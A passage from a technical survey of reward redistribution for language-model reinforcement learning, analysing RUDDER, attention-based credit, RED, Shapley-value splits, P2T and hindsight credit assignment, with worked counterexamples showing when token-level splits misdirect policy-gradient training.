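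Late states that record what happened earlier cause a problem. Suppose an agent must pick up a key to open a door, and every later state shows that it holds the key. The network can then predict the return from the last state alone, which leaves no credit for picking up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. They address it by feeding the network the changes between successive states. The key then appears only in the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember it from then on.

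They also considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that attribute a finished prediction to the parts of the input. Both use information from later in the run to set the reward for an earlier step. They prefer differences of predictions because, they argue, rewards that depend on later steps look random to the learner and so have high variance. In an appendix, they raise a more serious objection in a different context, tracing the problem with look-ahead advice to a reward that depends on the next action.

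### What the experiments measured

In a task named The Choice, only the first action affects the expected final reward, and chance determines everything afterwards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with Q-learning and with Monte Carlo learning, which credits an action with the return that followed it. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 trials.

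| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay. The RUDDER paper describes the method's advantage over Q-learning as exponential in the delay, although Q-learning's time grew more like a power of the delay over this range. For language models, the relevant comparison is with Monte Carlo, since giving every token the full score is a Monte Carlo method. RUDDER was about six times as fast as Monte Carlo at a delay of 20.

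A second task, Trace-Back, tests how quickly information about a late reward reaches early actions. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER needed about 1,049 episodes and Q-learning 186,874. Potential-based shaping, with potentials derived from RUDDER's predictions, needed at least 170,455, and the best variant of look-back advice, which uses potentials of past actions, needed 35,852. The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo, which the paper notes solves the task very fast. The gap therefore comes from value estimates spreading slowly from late steps to early ones, which is not a problem for a trainer that credits every token with the full score.

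The largest test added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds per game. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and lower in 23. The clearest gains came in games with long delays. Scores rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest, but fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. The authors blame most failures on the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero. In theory, the optimal policies were the same with and without RUDDER in every game, so the theorem cannot explain the gains or the losses, which came from what happened during training.

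The Atari experiments also used no hindsight information, because the program computed each reward as soon as the LSTM had read the current frame. RUDDER's success there is evidence for splits based on the past, but it provides little evidence about splits that a program makes after reading the finished run.

### A split that trains the wrong answer

Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, because training can settle at stable points that are not optimal. In a follow-up, Holzleitner and colleagues prove that RUDDER's updates converge to a local minimum of two losses. One loss measures how well the network predicts the return. The other measures how well the learner's estimated action values match the redistributed rewards, and even a perfect match is only as useful as those rewards.

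*RUDDER* nevertheless makes a much stronger claim, that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning". A two-token response is enough to show that this is false for splits that use hindsight information.

Suppose the model always opens with the same token and then writes either C or D. The response ending in C scores 1, and the one ending in D scores 0.8. After the response is complete, a program splits the score as follows.

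| Second token | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A program could plausibly produce such a split. It might give the opening most of the credit for C, because C follows naturally from it, but treat D as a separate decision. The totals equal the original scores, so Theorem 1 applies, and the best policy is to write C every time.

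Now train with reward-to-go. The first token has a probability of 1 and nothing to learn. The second token's credit is 0.2 for C and 0.72 for D. If $p$ is the probability of C and each token has its own logit, the expected update to C's logit is

$$p(1-p)(0.2-0.72)=-0.52\,p(1-p),$$

where the true policy gradient would be $p(1-p)(1-0.8)=+0.2\,p(1-p)$. The update has the wrong sign at every value of $p$ between 0 and 1. Even a model that starts with C at 99% ends up writing D, with an expected score of 0.8. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because it lowers both credits by the same amount. More samples don't help either, since the error is in the average update and not in the noise.

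A KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. If the reference model gives C and D equal probabilities and $\beta=0.5$, the KL-regularised optimum gives C a probability of 59.9%, whether or not the score is split across tokens. Training with reward-to-go and the exact gradient of the penalty instead settles at 26.1%, because it balances the penalty against credits of 0.2 for C and 0.72 for D. The split leaves both the set of return maximisers and the KL-regularised optimum unchanged, but training does not reach either.

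The problem would not show up in the losses that Holzleitner and colleagues analyse. For the second token, estimated values of 0.2 for C and 0.72 for D fit the redistributed rewards perfectly, and a learner that picks the action with the higher estimate picks D.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue from the Bellman optimality equation that a policy which is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. The equation expresses the best value of a state in terms of the next reward and the best value of the next state. It assumes that rewards already received do not depend on what the learner does next. In the example they do, so C is better by 0.2 when rewards are counted from the start, but D is better by 0.52 when they are counted from the second token onward.

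### The missing term

We can calculate the error for any split. Write $g_t$ for $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The correct gradient multiplies each $g_t$ by the full score, which is the sum of all the token rewards. Dividing this sum at token $t$ gives

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\sum_{k\ge t} r_k\Big]}_{\text{reward-to-go}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\sum_{k<t} r_k\Big]}_{\text{missing term}} .$$

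Reward-to-go leaves out the rewards that came before each token. Their contribution to the gradient averages to zero as long as earlier rewards do not depend on later tokens. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that leaving them out roughly halves the noise from the rewards if each reward contributes the same variance.

To see exactly what is lost under a hindsight split, fix the prefix $s_t$ and let

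$$\rho(v)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<t} r_k \;\Big|\; s_t,\;y_t=v\Big]$$

be the average total that the earlier tokens receive when the next token is $v$. The contribution of this prefix to the missing term is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\rho(v).$$

If $\rho(v)$ is the same for every $v$, it factors out of the sum, and the remaining sum is zero. If each prefix has its own logits, this condition is also necessary. The missing update to the logit of $v$ is then $\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,(\rho(v)-\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average of $\rho$ under the policy's next-token distribution. These updates are all zero only when $\rho$ is constant across the tokens with positive probability.

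The formula also shows that reward-to-go undervalues a token if writing it leads the program to assign more reward to earlier tokens, and overvalues it if writing it leads the program to assign them less. In the example, the program assigns 0.8 to the first token if C is written and 0.08 if D is written. Reward-to-go therefore omits $0.72\,p(1-p)$ from the update to C's logit. Adding this to the $-0.52\,p(1-p)$ from reward-to-go gives the correct $0.2\,p(1-p)$.

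Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a property that guarantees the condition for every policy. A redistribution is causal if a token's expected reward given the whole response equals its expected reward given only the response up to and including that token. They introduce this as a special case and do not require it in Theorem 1. A redistribution that is not causal can still satisfy the condition for a particular policy if its dependence on later tokens averages out, but the condition can fail once training changes the policy.

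On text, causal redistribution is equivalent to potential-based shaping. If the potential of each unfinished prefix is the sum of the rewards so far, and the potential of the completion is zero, then each token before the last receives a shaping bonus equal to its redistributed reward. The last token receives the score minus the rewards already given, which is also its redistributed reward. Causal redistribution therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as shaping does, and a redistribution on text can differ from shaping only by using hindsight.

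RUDDER's differences of predictions are causal, and so is its correction at the end of the run. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that in some experiments they spread the correction evenly over all steps. This brings in hindsight, because the size of the correction depends on the outcome. For a response of $T$ tokens, token $t$'s reward-to-go then becomes, apart from a valid baseline,

$$\frac{T-t+1}{T}\,R+\frac{t-1}{T}\,\hat g,$$

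where $\hat g$ is the network's final prediction. The last tokens learn almost entirely from the prediction instead of the true score.

When response lengths vary, even splitting the score equally among tokens can reverse which response the update favours. Suppose an untrained network always predicts zero, so the whole score counts as the correction and each token receives $R/T$. After the first token, the model can finish with one more token and score 1, or continue to ten tokens and score 0.8. The second token's reward-to-go is half of 1, or 0.5, in the short response and nine tenths of 0.8, or 0.72, in the long one. The update therefore favours the longer response, even though its score is lower.

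### Full returns, discounts and critics

A trainer can remove the error by crediting every token with the sum of all the rewards in the response, including the earlier ones. In the two-token example, the second token's credit is then 1 for C and 0.8 for D, and training moves towards C. But this sum is the original score, so the split no longer has any effect. With a causal split the trainer can use reward-to-go and keep the reduction in noise. With a hindsight split, plain reward-to-go risks a wrong average update, and the full return throws the hindsight information away. (Other uses of finished responses can avoid this choice, at a price.)

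RUDDER's version of policy gradient credits an action with only its immediate redistributed reward, rather than the full reward-to-go. This is correct for the ideal split, where the expected future rewards are zero, but with an inaccurate predictor it can favour the wrong action even when the split is causal. Suppose opening A leads to a score of 0.4 and opening B to 0.6, but the network predicts 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B. The immediate rewards then favour A. The corrections, −0.3 for A and +0.1 for B, come later, so only the reward-to-go, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, favours B. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note this problem and propose estimating the expected future rewards and adding them back.

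Discounting causes a different kind of error, because it can change the best policy. Theorem 1 for redistributed scores relies on undiscounted sums, and *RUDDER*'s algorithms therefore assume $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward on the first token counts in full, but the same reward on the hundredth token is multiplied by about 0.37. Suppose that every response that opens with a refusal scores 0.5, and the program gives this reward on the first token. A full answer of 100 tokens scores 1, and the program gives this reward on the last token. The refusal then has a discounted return of 0.5 and the full answer about 0.37, so the best policy under the discounted reward is to refuse, even though the split is causal and its undiscounted totals are correct. To preserve the optimum under discounting, the program would have to preserve the discounted sum of each response.

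Bootstrapping, which uses a critic's estimates in place of rewards still to come, can introduce further errors. Suppose that, from some prefix, token E leads to an expected score of 0.7 and token F to 0.5, and the critic's estimate before the choice is 0.6. A new causal split then gives an immediate reward of 0.1 for E and 0.4 for F, and the rest later. If the critic still predicts the full score, PPO's credit at $\lambda=0$ is $0.1+0.7-0.6=0.2$ for E and $0.4+0.5-0.6=0.3$ for F. This counts the immediate rewards twice and gives F more credit, even though E leads to a higher expected score. Once the critic has learned the new rewards, its estimates after E and F fall to 0.6 and 0.1, and the credits become 0.1 and −0.1.

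In the Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a separate value estimate for the redistributed reward, which avoids this mismatch once the estimate is accurate. They also averaged the advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, giving the redistributed one zero weight when the LSTM's final prediction was off by a fifth or more of the maximum possible error. These precautions limit the damage from poor predictions, but they would not restore the missing term under a hindsight split, because even a perfectly accurate critic could be estimating the wrong quantity. In the two-token example, an exact critic of reward-to-go predicts a value between 0.2 and 0.72 before the second token, so D still has a positive advantage and C a negative one.

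### Hindsight information and reference information

A reward can use the correct answer without depending on the future. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the training data lists the answer 408. After each prefix, a program computes the probability that the model would give 408 if it had to answer immediately, and uses this probability as the potential. The model never sees the listed answer, but this reference information was fixed before the model wrote anything. It is constant for a given prompt, so the potential $\Phi(s_t,408)$ is still a function of the state. If the program also sets the potential of the completed response to zero, this is ordinary potential-based shaping, and the expected gradient doesn't change. The same holds if the program picks one of several listed solutions at random before the response begins, because the choice doesn't depend on the model's tokens.

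A small change in the procedure can introduce hindsight. Suppose the response ends with the wrong answer 398, and the program measures how much each prefix raised the probability of 398. The potential of an early prefix then depends on an answer the model wrote later. The same problem arises if the program waits for the finished response, finds the listed solution that most resembles it, and compares every prefix with that solution. The solutions were listed in advance, but the model's later tokens determine which one the program uses.

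The distinction also applies to learned predictors. A network trained on earlier responses uses no hindsight about the current response if its only input is the current prefix, even though those earlier responses were complete. But if the trainer fits the network to the current response before using it to split that response's score, the network may memorise the outcome, and its predictions for early prefixes may then depend on it. Setting the rewards before fitting the network to the new responses prevents this.

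Rescaling the rewards at the end can also introduce hindsight. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's difference rule to segments of a model's reasoning, estimating the values from a reference answer and solution. It then normalises the segments' shares over the finished response, so an early segment's reward can depend on later ones. If shares are proportional to the gains, a first segment that raises the estimate by 0.2 receives 40% of the reward when all the segments together raise it by 0.5, but 80% when they raise it by 0.25.

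## Do attention-based and other reward-model splits keep the optimum, as their authors say?

RUDDER has to train a network to predict the return before it can split the return across steps. When the score comes from a reward model, such a network already exists, and several groups have examined its internals to find which tokens produced the score. Most of them say their split leaves the optimal policy unchanged, citing the shaping theorem. The theorem covers one of these methods, but others keep the optimal policy for a different reason, which guarantees much less about training.

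### How Attention Based Credit splits the score

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights to split its score among the generated tokens. Each layer of a transformer builds a new representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. The reward model computes its score from the final token's representation, so Chan and colleagues use the last layer's weights for that token. The layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Chan and colleagues average the weights over the heads, drop those on the prompt and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Each generated token then receives its weight times the score. If a response of four tokens scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the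 tokens receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2. The method adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), has two versions. One adds these shares to the original reward, so the last token still receives the full score. The other gives the shares a weight $b$ between 0 and 1 and the original reward a weight of $1-b$.

### The potential in the proof

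Chan and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that a policy which is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one. To prove it, they look for a potential whose changes equal the shares, and propose

$$\Phi(s)=r_C\sum_{t=0}^{I(s)}\alpha_t ,$$

where $r_C$ is the score of the finished response, $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of token $t$, and $I(s)$ is the position of the last token written so far. In the example with four tokens, the potential rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 2.

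The changes are correct, but $\Phi$ is not a function of the state. In the example, $\Phi$ is 0.6 after two tokens. If the model had continued differently, scored 1 and produced weights of 0.4 and 0.3 on the same two tokens, $\Phi$ would have been 0.7. A potential can depend on the history of everything written so far, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it, but not on what comes next.

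Chan and colleagues define $r_C$ as the score of the completion the model would generate from the current prefix. This completion would be a function of the prefix if the model always chose its most likely token, but in training the model samples its tokens. When it samples a less likely token, the expected completion, its score, and the weights of all earlier tokens change. The change in $\Phi$ at that token then no longer equals the token's share.

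The potential also violates the terminal condition, because it ends at the full score instead of zero. The total bonus therefore equals the score, and the first version of ABC doubles every response's total reward. The same responses still maximise return, but the KL-regularised optimum moves as if $\beta$ had been halved. In the earlier example with three answers and $\beta=0.5$, doubling the reward would cut the wrong answer's share from 5.5% to 0.8%.

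The second version leaves every total reward unchanged, so it preserves both the policies that maximise return and the KL-regularised optimum. Chan and colleagues extend their proposition to this version only for $b$ below 1, where some of the original reward remains, but the equal-totals argument also covers $b=1$. Their conclusion about the best policy is therefore correct, though it follows from return equivalence rather than from shaping.

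This difference matters because shaping also preserves the expected policy gradient, while keeping the total reward the same does not. Chan and colleagues conclude that ABC has no risk of objective mismatch if training converges on an optimal policy, but their proof does not show that PPO will converge on one.

### Where ABC can lead training

With $b=1$, the reward-to-go of token $t$ is

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\alpha_k R=R\Big(1-\sum_{k<t}\alpha_k\Big).$$

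This is the true score times a factor that depends on how much attention falls on the earlier tokens, and what the model writes next can change that factor. The two-token counterexample to RUDDER's claim is a split of this kind, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the response that ends in C and 0.1 and 0.9 for the one that ends in D. ABC would train that model to write D, which scores 0.8, instead of C, which scores 1. Mixing in the original reward helps only if its weight is large enough. With weight $b$ on the attention-based reward and $1-b$ on the original, the second token's credit is $1-0.8b$ for C and $0.8-0.08b$ for D, so C gets more credit only when $b$ is below about 0.28.

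The totals do not prevent this, because the average reward-to-go update stays the same if we replace each token's reward with its average over all the ways the model might continue from there. This holds because the update direction for a token depends only on the text up to that token. If C and D are equally likely, the first token's reward becomes 0.44 in both responses, and the totals become 0.64 for C and 1.16 for D. The update follows these averaged totals, even though the shares of every sampled response add up to its true score.

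ABC's updates also change when a constant is added to the reward model's scores, although that constant is arbitrary. Reward models learn from pairs of responses, and their training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. In ordinary policy training the constant acts as a baseline, but under ABC it can reverse the update. If we subtract 1 from both scores in the example, C scores 0 and D scores −0.2. The second token's credits are then 0 and −0.18, so training now moves towards C.

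How much this matters in practice depends on which tokens get the attention. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a film review in which ABC gives most of the reward to tokens near the end, including the final full stop, and almost none to the words that matter. This makes ABC less useful but also safer. If 95% of the attention is on the last token, every token's reward-to-go is at least 95% of a positive score, so the split can make training prefer a worse response only if it scores nearly as well as the better one.

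Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary training on the unsplit score and with splitting it equally among all tokens. They used PPO and the same total reward for all three. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and model | Unsplit | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
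| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, ABC reached unsplit training's best average in fewer than half the steps, and results improved steadily as $b$ rose. An automatic judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from unsplit training 69% of the time. Most of the gain in average reward on dialogue did not require the attention weights, however, because the equal split achieved it too. When the researchers forced the model to write longer reviews, more runs with the unsplit score failed, but those that succeeded did about as well as before. Since the original reward model supplied all these scores, the results are evidence that training with ABC did not end at a much worse point on these tasks. Averages over a whole run can't distinguish a better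 end point from faster learning.

### RED pays for changes in the score so far

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, also start from an existing reward model, but they apply its scoring layer after every token instead of only after the last. With $R(s)$ for the score of prefix $s$, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=R(s_{t+1})-R(s_t).$$

In an example from Li and colleagues, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, answers "Yes", and then elaborates. The word "Yes" receives the largest reward because it raises the score most. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes RED as training a small regression model on the reward model's internal representations, but Li and colleagues use the existing reward model without training anything new.

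RED is potential-based shaping. Let the potential of every unfinished prefix be its score $R(s)$, and let the potential of the completion be zero. Before the last token the original reward is zero, so the shaped reward is $R(s_{t+1})-R(s_t)$, which is RED's reward. On the last token the original reward is the final score, so the shaped reward is the final score minus the score of the preceding prefix, which also matches RED. RED therefore preserves the policies that maximise return, the KL-regularised optimum and the expected policy gradient.

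Each reward in RED depends only on the current prefix and the next token, because it is computed from two successive prefixes and the longer one contains the shorter. This holds only if the reward model reads from left to right, as the LLaMA models in Li and colleagues' experiments do; otherwise RED would use hindsight information. Li and colleagues instead say that the rewards "depend on the complete sequence rather than solely the current state", because each involves two prefixes.

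The paper gives two arguments that the optimum is unchanged. The first is that the total redistributed reward differs from the original score only by the score of the bare prompt, which cancels in the KL-regularised optimum. The second applies the shaping theorem, with the prefix score as the potential. Both arguments are sound if the potential drops to zero at the end, a condition the paper doesn't state. The appendix also proves that each token's advantage stays the same.

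The appendix derives the optimal probability of each token incorrectly. Its formula multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{r_t/\beta}$ and rescales, which ignores later rewards. Suppose two openings are equally likely under the reference model, and each has only one possible completion. The reward model scores the openings 0.7 and 0.5, but the completed responses 0.4 and 0.6. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula gives the first opening a probability of 60%, while the KL-regularised optimum gives it 40%. RED does not use this formula, so the mistake does not affect the method.

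If RED leaves every exact advantage unchanged, any benefit must come from the critic or from sampling. A critic that starts at zero and trains on RED's rewards produces the same credits as one that starts at the reward model's score for each prefix and trains on the unsplit score. RED therefore helps PPO early in training if those prefix scores are informative. They may not be, because people usually train reward models only on finished responses. Poor prefix scores can slow or disturb learning, but they don't change the optimum.

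Li and colleagues tested how well RED tolerates errors by adding random noise to the reward of every token except the last and subtracting the total from the last one. RED still did better than training on the unsplit score. They take this to support RUDDER's claim that even a poor split leads to good results. But the noise averages to zero whatever the model writes next, so it adds nothing to the term missing from reward-to-go. The test shows that training can tolerate a noisy split, but a biased split could still mislead it.

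### Why ABC's low scores do not show a shifted optimum

Li and colleagues also compared RED and ABC directly, training models on the Nectar dataset of questions and on summaries of Reddit posts. They report the following average rewards on the test set.

| Task and base model | Before training | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
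| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

ABC did worse than plain PPO in all four rows. On questions, LLaMA3-8B scored slightly lower after training with ABC than before, and GPT-4 preferred the untrained model's answers in 52.5% of comparisons and ABC's in 28%. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights misguide the model because they do not capture how much each token contributed to the score.

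Both versions of ABC preserve the ranking of responses, so ABC cannot have changed which ones maximise the return. Training may have headed for a worse end point, as in the two-token example, or for the right one more slowly or less steadily. The question-answering runs used 5,000 prompts and a single round of training, so we can't tell from their final scores which happened.

RED's results show how much the reward can change even when the training target stays the same. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, RED raised the reward by 2.0 over plain PPO, although the expected policy gradient is identical for every policy. ABC lowered it by 1.9. Invariant shaping can also lower the reward. On another task, Li and colleagues combined a reward model for helpfulness with one for harm, using half the difference between the two as the reward. Judging by their average scores, RED raised this combined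 reward in one of three comparisons and lowered it in the other two.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on dialogue and measured a reward of 6.24 with ABC and 5.94 with the unsplit score. They used the same dataset and models as Chan and colleagues, so ABC's results may depend on the task, the reward model or the PPO settings.

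### Shapley values

Attention weights are never negative, so ABC gives every token a reward of the same sign as the score. A harmful phrase in a good response still gets a positive share. Two groups have instead used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average change in the total when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

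Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I like apples", which scores 2.1. To find the value of part of the text, they mask the other words. "I" adds 0.3 when it comes first, 0.4 when it is added to "like", 0.1 when it is added to "apples" and 0.4 when it is added to both. Its average over all six orders in which the words can be added is 0.32. "Like" receives 0.62 and "apples" 1.17, and the three values add up to 2.1 apart from rounding. When the words are added in the order they appear in the text, the increases are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. RED uses only this order, which is the only one where no word's reward depends on later words.

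Koo and colleagues claim that every additive method of this kind is potential-based shaping. Their proof has the same flaw as Chan and colleagues'. The potential of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' values, but those values come from an analysis of the whole text. In practice they turn the values into positive shares that add up to 1, which again loses the negative contributions. They then try different weights for several kinds of shares and the original reward, and keep the weights that lead to the highest reward on validation prompts. These trials offer some protection that the proof does not, since a split that trained the model towards low-scoring responses would do badly in them. With Shapley shares alone, the model scored 5.91, about the same as with the unsplit score. A tuned mixture that included shares from LIME, another explanation method, reached 6.58.

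Cao and colleagues' method, SCAR, uses Shapley values directly as rewards. It calculates them for tokens, phrases or sentences, putting blanks in place of the units left out of each subset it scores. Each unit's reward goes on its last token, and a setting determines how much of the original reward remains. Computing exact values would require scoring every subset of units, so SCAR uses an approximation that groups neighbouring units. Even the boundaries between phrases come from a grammatical analysis of the finished response.

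Theorem 3.1 of the SCAR paper states that a policy is optimal under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original ones. The proof starts with the shaping theorem and a claim that the change in reward is a difference of potentials, but it shows only that the total rewards are equal. Equal totals are enough to prove the theorem and to preserve the KL-regularised optimum, but they do not make SCAR a form of shaping, which is what the paper's conclusion calls it.

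A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a film review opens with "Far from" and continues with either "dull" or "home, but charming". "Far from dull" scores 1, and "Far from home, but charming" scores 0.8. On their own, "Far from" scores 0.2, "dull" 0.1 and "home, but charming" 0.7. The Shapley values are as follows.

| Continuation | Value of "Far from" | Value of the continuation | Total |
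|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| "home, but charming" | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

"Dull" is a good choice only because of the words before it, so the Shapley value divides the credit between "dull" and those words. This may be a fair account of how the review got its score. But "Far from" was already there when the model chose the continuation, and "dull" was the best choice at that point. Reward-to-go gives "dull" 0.45 and the alternative 0.65, so training favours the review with the lower score. Cao and colleagues kept 20% of the original reward in two of their three tasks. With that mixture, "dull" gets 0.56 and the alternative still gets more, at 0.68. At least half of the reward would have to stay on the last token to correct the order.

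In the paper's experiments, SCAR raised the reward on all three tasks, averaged over five runs. The reward rose from 6.86 with the unsplit score to 9.27 on film reviews with GPT-2, from 1.60 to 4.35 on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, and from 6.93 to 7.31 on dialogue with OpenLLaMA. Language models acting as judges preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's 60.3% of the time and its dialogue responses 54.9% of the time. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases, and one run of each reached similar rewards. As with ABC, the scores come from the original reward model, so the problem in the example did not dominate on these tasks. None of the tasks tested a case where a good continuation depends on an opening that is weak without it.

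### Attribution added to the advantage

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, work with mathematical reasoning and a process reward model, a network that rates each step of a solution. Their method, P2T, estimates how much a step's rating would change if a meaningless padding token replaced each token in the step, one at a time. Computing this exactly would take one run of the network per token, so they approximate all the changes at once from the gradient of the rating, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

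Let $R_s$ be the rating of a step and $w_i$ token $i$'s share of the absolute changes within it. The token then receives

$$R_s+0.5\,w_i R_s ,$$

and P2T adds this directly to the token's GRPO advantage. The hindsight is limited here, since the rating reads nothing beyond the end of the current step. But the totals are not preserved. The tokens of a 100-token step with a rating of 0.8 receive 80.4 between them, on top of the advantage from the final answer. Wu and colleagues offer no proof that the optimum stays the same, and in general it does not.

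Suppose a solution can begin with either of two single-token steps. The first is rated 0.8 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. The second is rated 0.4 and always leads to a correct answer. P2T adds 1.2 to the first step's advantage and 0.6 to the second's. If the model initially chooses them equally often, their average GRPO advantages in a large group are −0.23 and +0.23, so their combined credits are 0.97 and 0.83. The model therefore chooses the first step more often, which shrinks the difference between the GRPO advantages. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the model ends up always choosing the first step and is right 90% of the time, whereas plain GRPO would have reached 100%. This would happen even without hindsight, because the ratings act as a second objective.

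A second objective can still be useful if the ratings are good. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO alone reached 48.0%, GRPO with unsplit step ratings reached 50.6%, and P2T reached 53.8%. P2T also beat GRPO alone on every benchmark for each of the other models on which they compared the two. With P2T, a smaller Qwen model matched GRPO's best result on one benchmark in a quarter to a third of the training steps.

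The gain from splitting the ratings is surprisingly large for such a small change in the reward. In a step of 100 tokens, the split raises the average token's reward by half a percent, so it could have much effect only if a few tokens receive most of the influence. The bonus depends on the size of the influence but not its sign, so in a step with a positive rating, a token that lowered the rating gets the same bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. A version that used the sign reached only 52.6%.

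Ielanskyi and colleagues found that attribution methods capture different aspects of a model's reasoning than do estimates of how much each part changed the chance of success. They argue that this is unavoidable when the attribution does not account for the correct solution. P2T's results also depend heavily on the process reward model that supplies the ratings. With a weaker one, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.0%, which removed about two thirds of the gain over plain GRPO.

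## When does conditioning on the outcome give exact credit?

Attention weights and Shapley values describe how a network arrived at a score, but they need not equal a token's advantage. Hindsight credit assignment instead uses the probability that the model had chosen a particular token, given how the response turned out. If we know that probability exactly, we can calculate the token's exact advantage from it. Three methods from 2026 apply this idea to language models that act over many steps, and each replaces the exact probability with something easier to obtain.

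### The hindsight distribution

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define the hindsight distribution $h(a\mid s,z)$ as the probability that the policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return turned out to be $z$. Bayes' rule relates it to the policy:

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the action made this return more likely. The expected return after $a$ is the sum of the possible returns, each times its probability, so we can substitute the ratio:

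$$Q(s,a)=\sum_z z\,P(z\mid s,a)=\sum_z z\,P(z\mid s)\,\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

The last sum averages over all responses that continue from $s$, including those with a different action at $s$. A single response can therefore help estimate the credit of every action.

To credit only the action that the model took, we need the ratio the other way up. Averaging $z\,\pi/h$ over the responses that chose $a$ gives $V(s)$, by the same substitution. Subtracting this from the average return after $a$ gives the advantage:

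$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,R)}\Big)R\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between two approaches to a problem. Approach A succeeds 80% of the time and approach B 20%, and a success scores 1. Half of all attempts succeed, so A's exact advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Of the successful attempts, 80% used A, so A's hindsight probability given success is 0.8. Each success with A gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and each failure gets 0. A succeeds 80% of the time, so its average credit is 0.3, which equals its exact advantage. Each success with B gets 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, so B's average credit is −0.3.

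If an inaccurate estimate puts A's hindsight probability at 0.4 and B's at 0.6, a success with A gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. A's average credit is then −0.2 and B's is about +0.03, so training moves towards B, although A is four times as likely to succeed. An inaccurate critic used only as a baseline cannot cause this reversal, which happens whenever the estimate for A falls below 0.5, the policy's own probability.

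### When the outcome gives the action away

Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that conditions on a later state instead of the return:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\Big],$$

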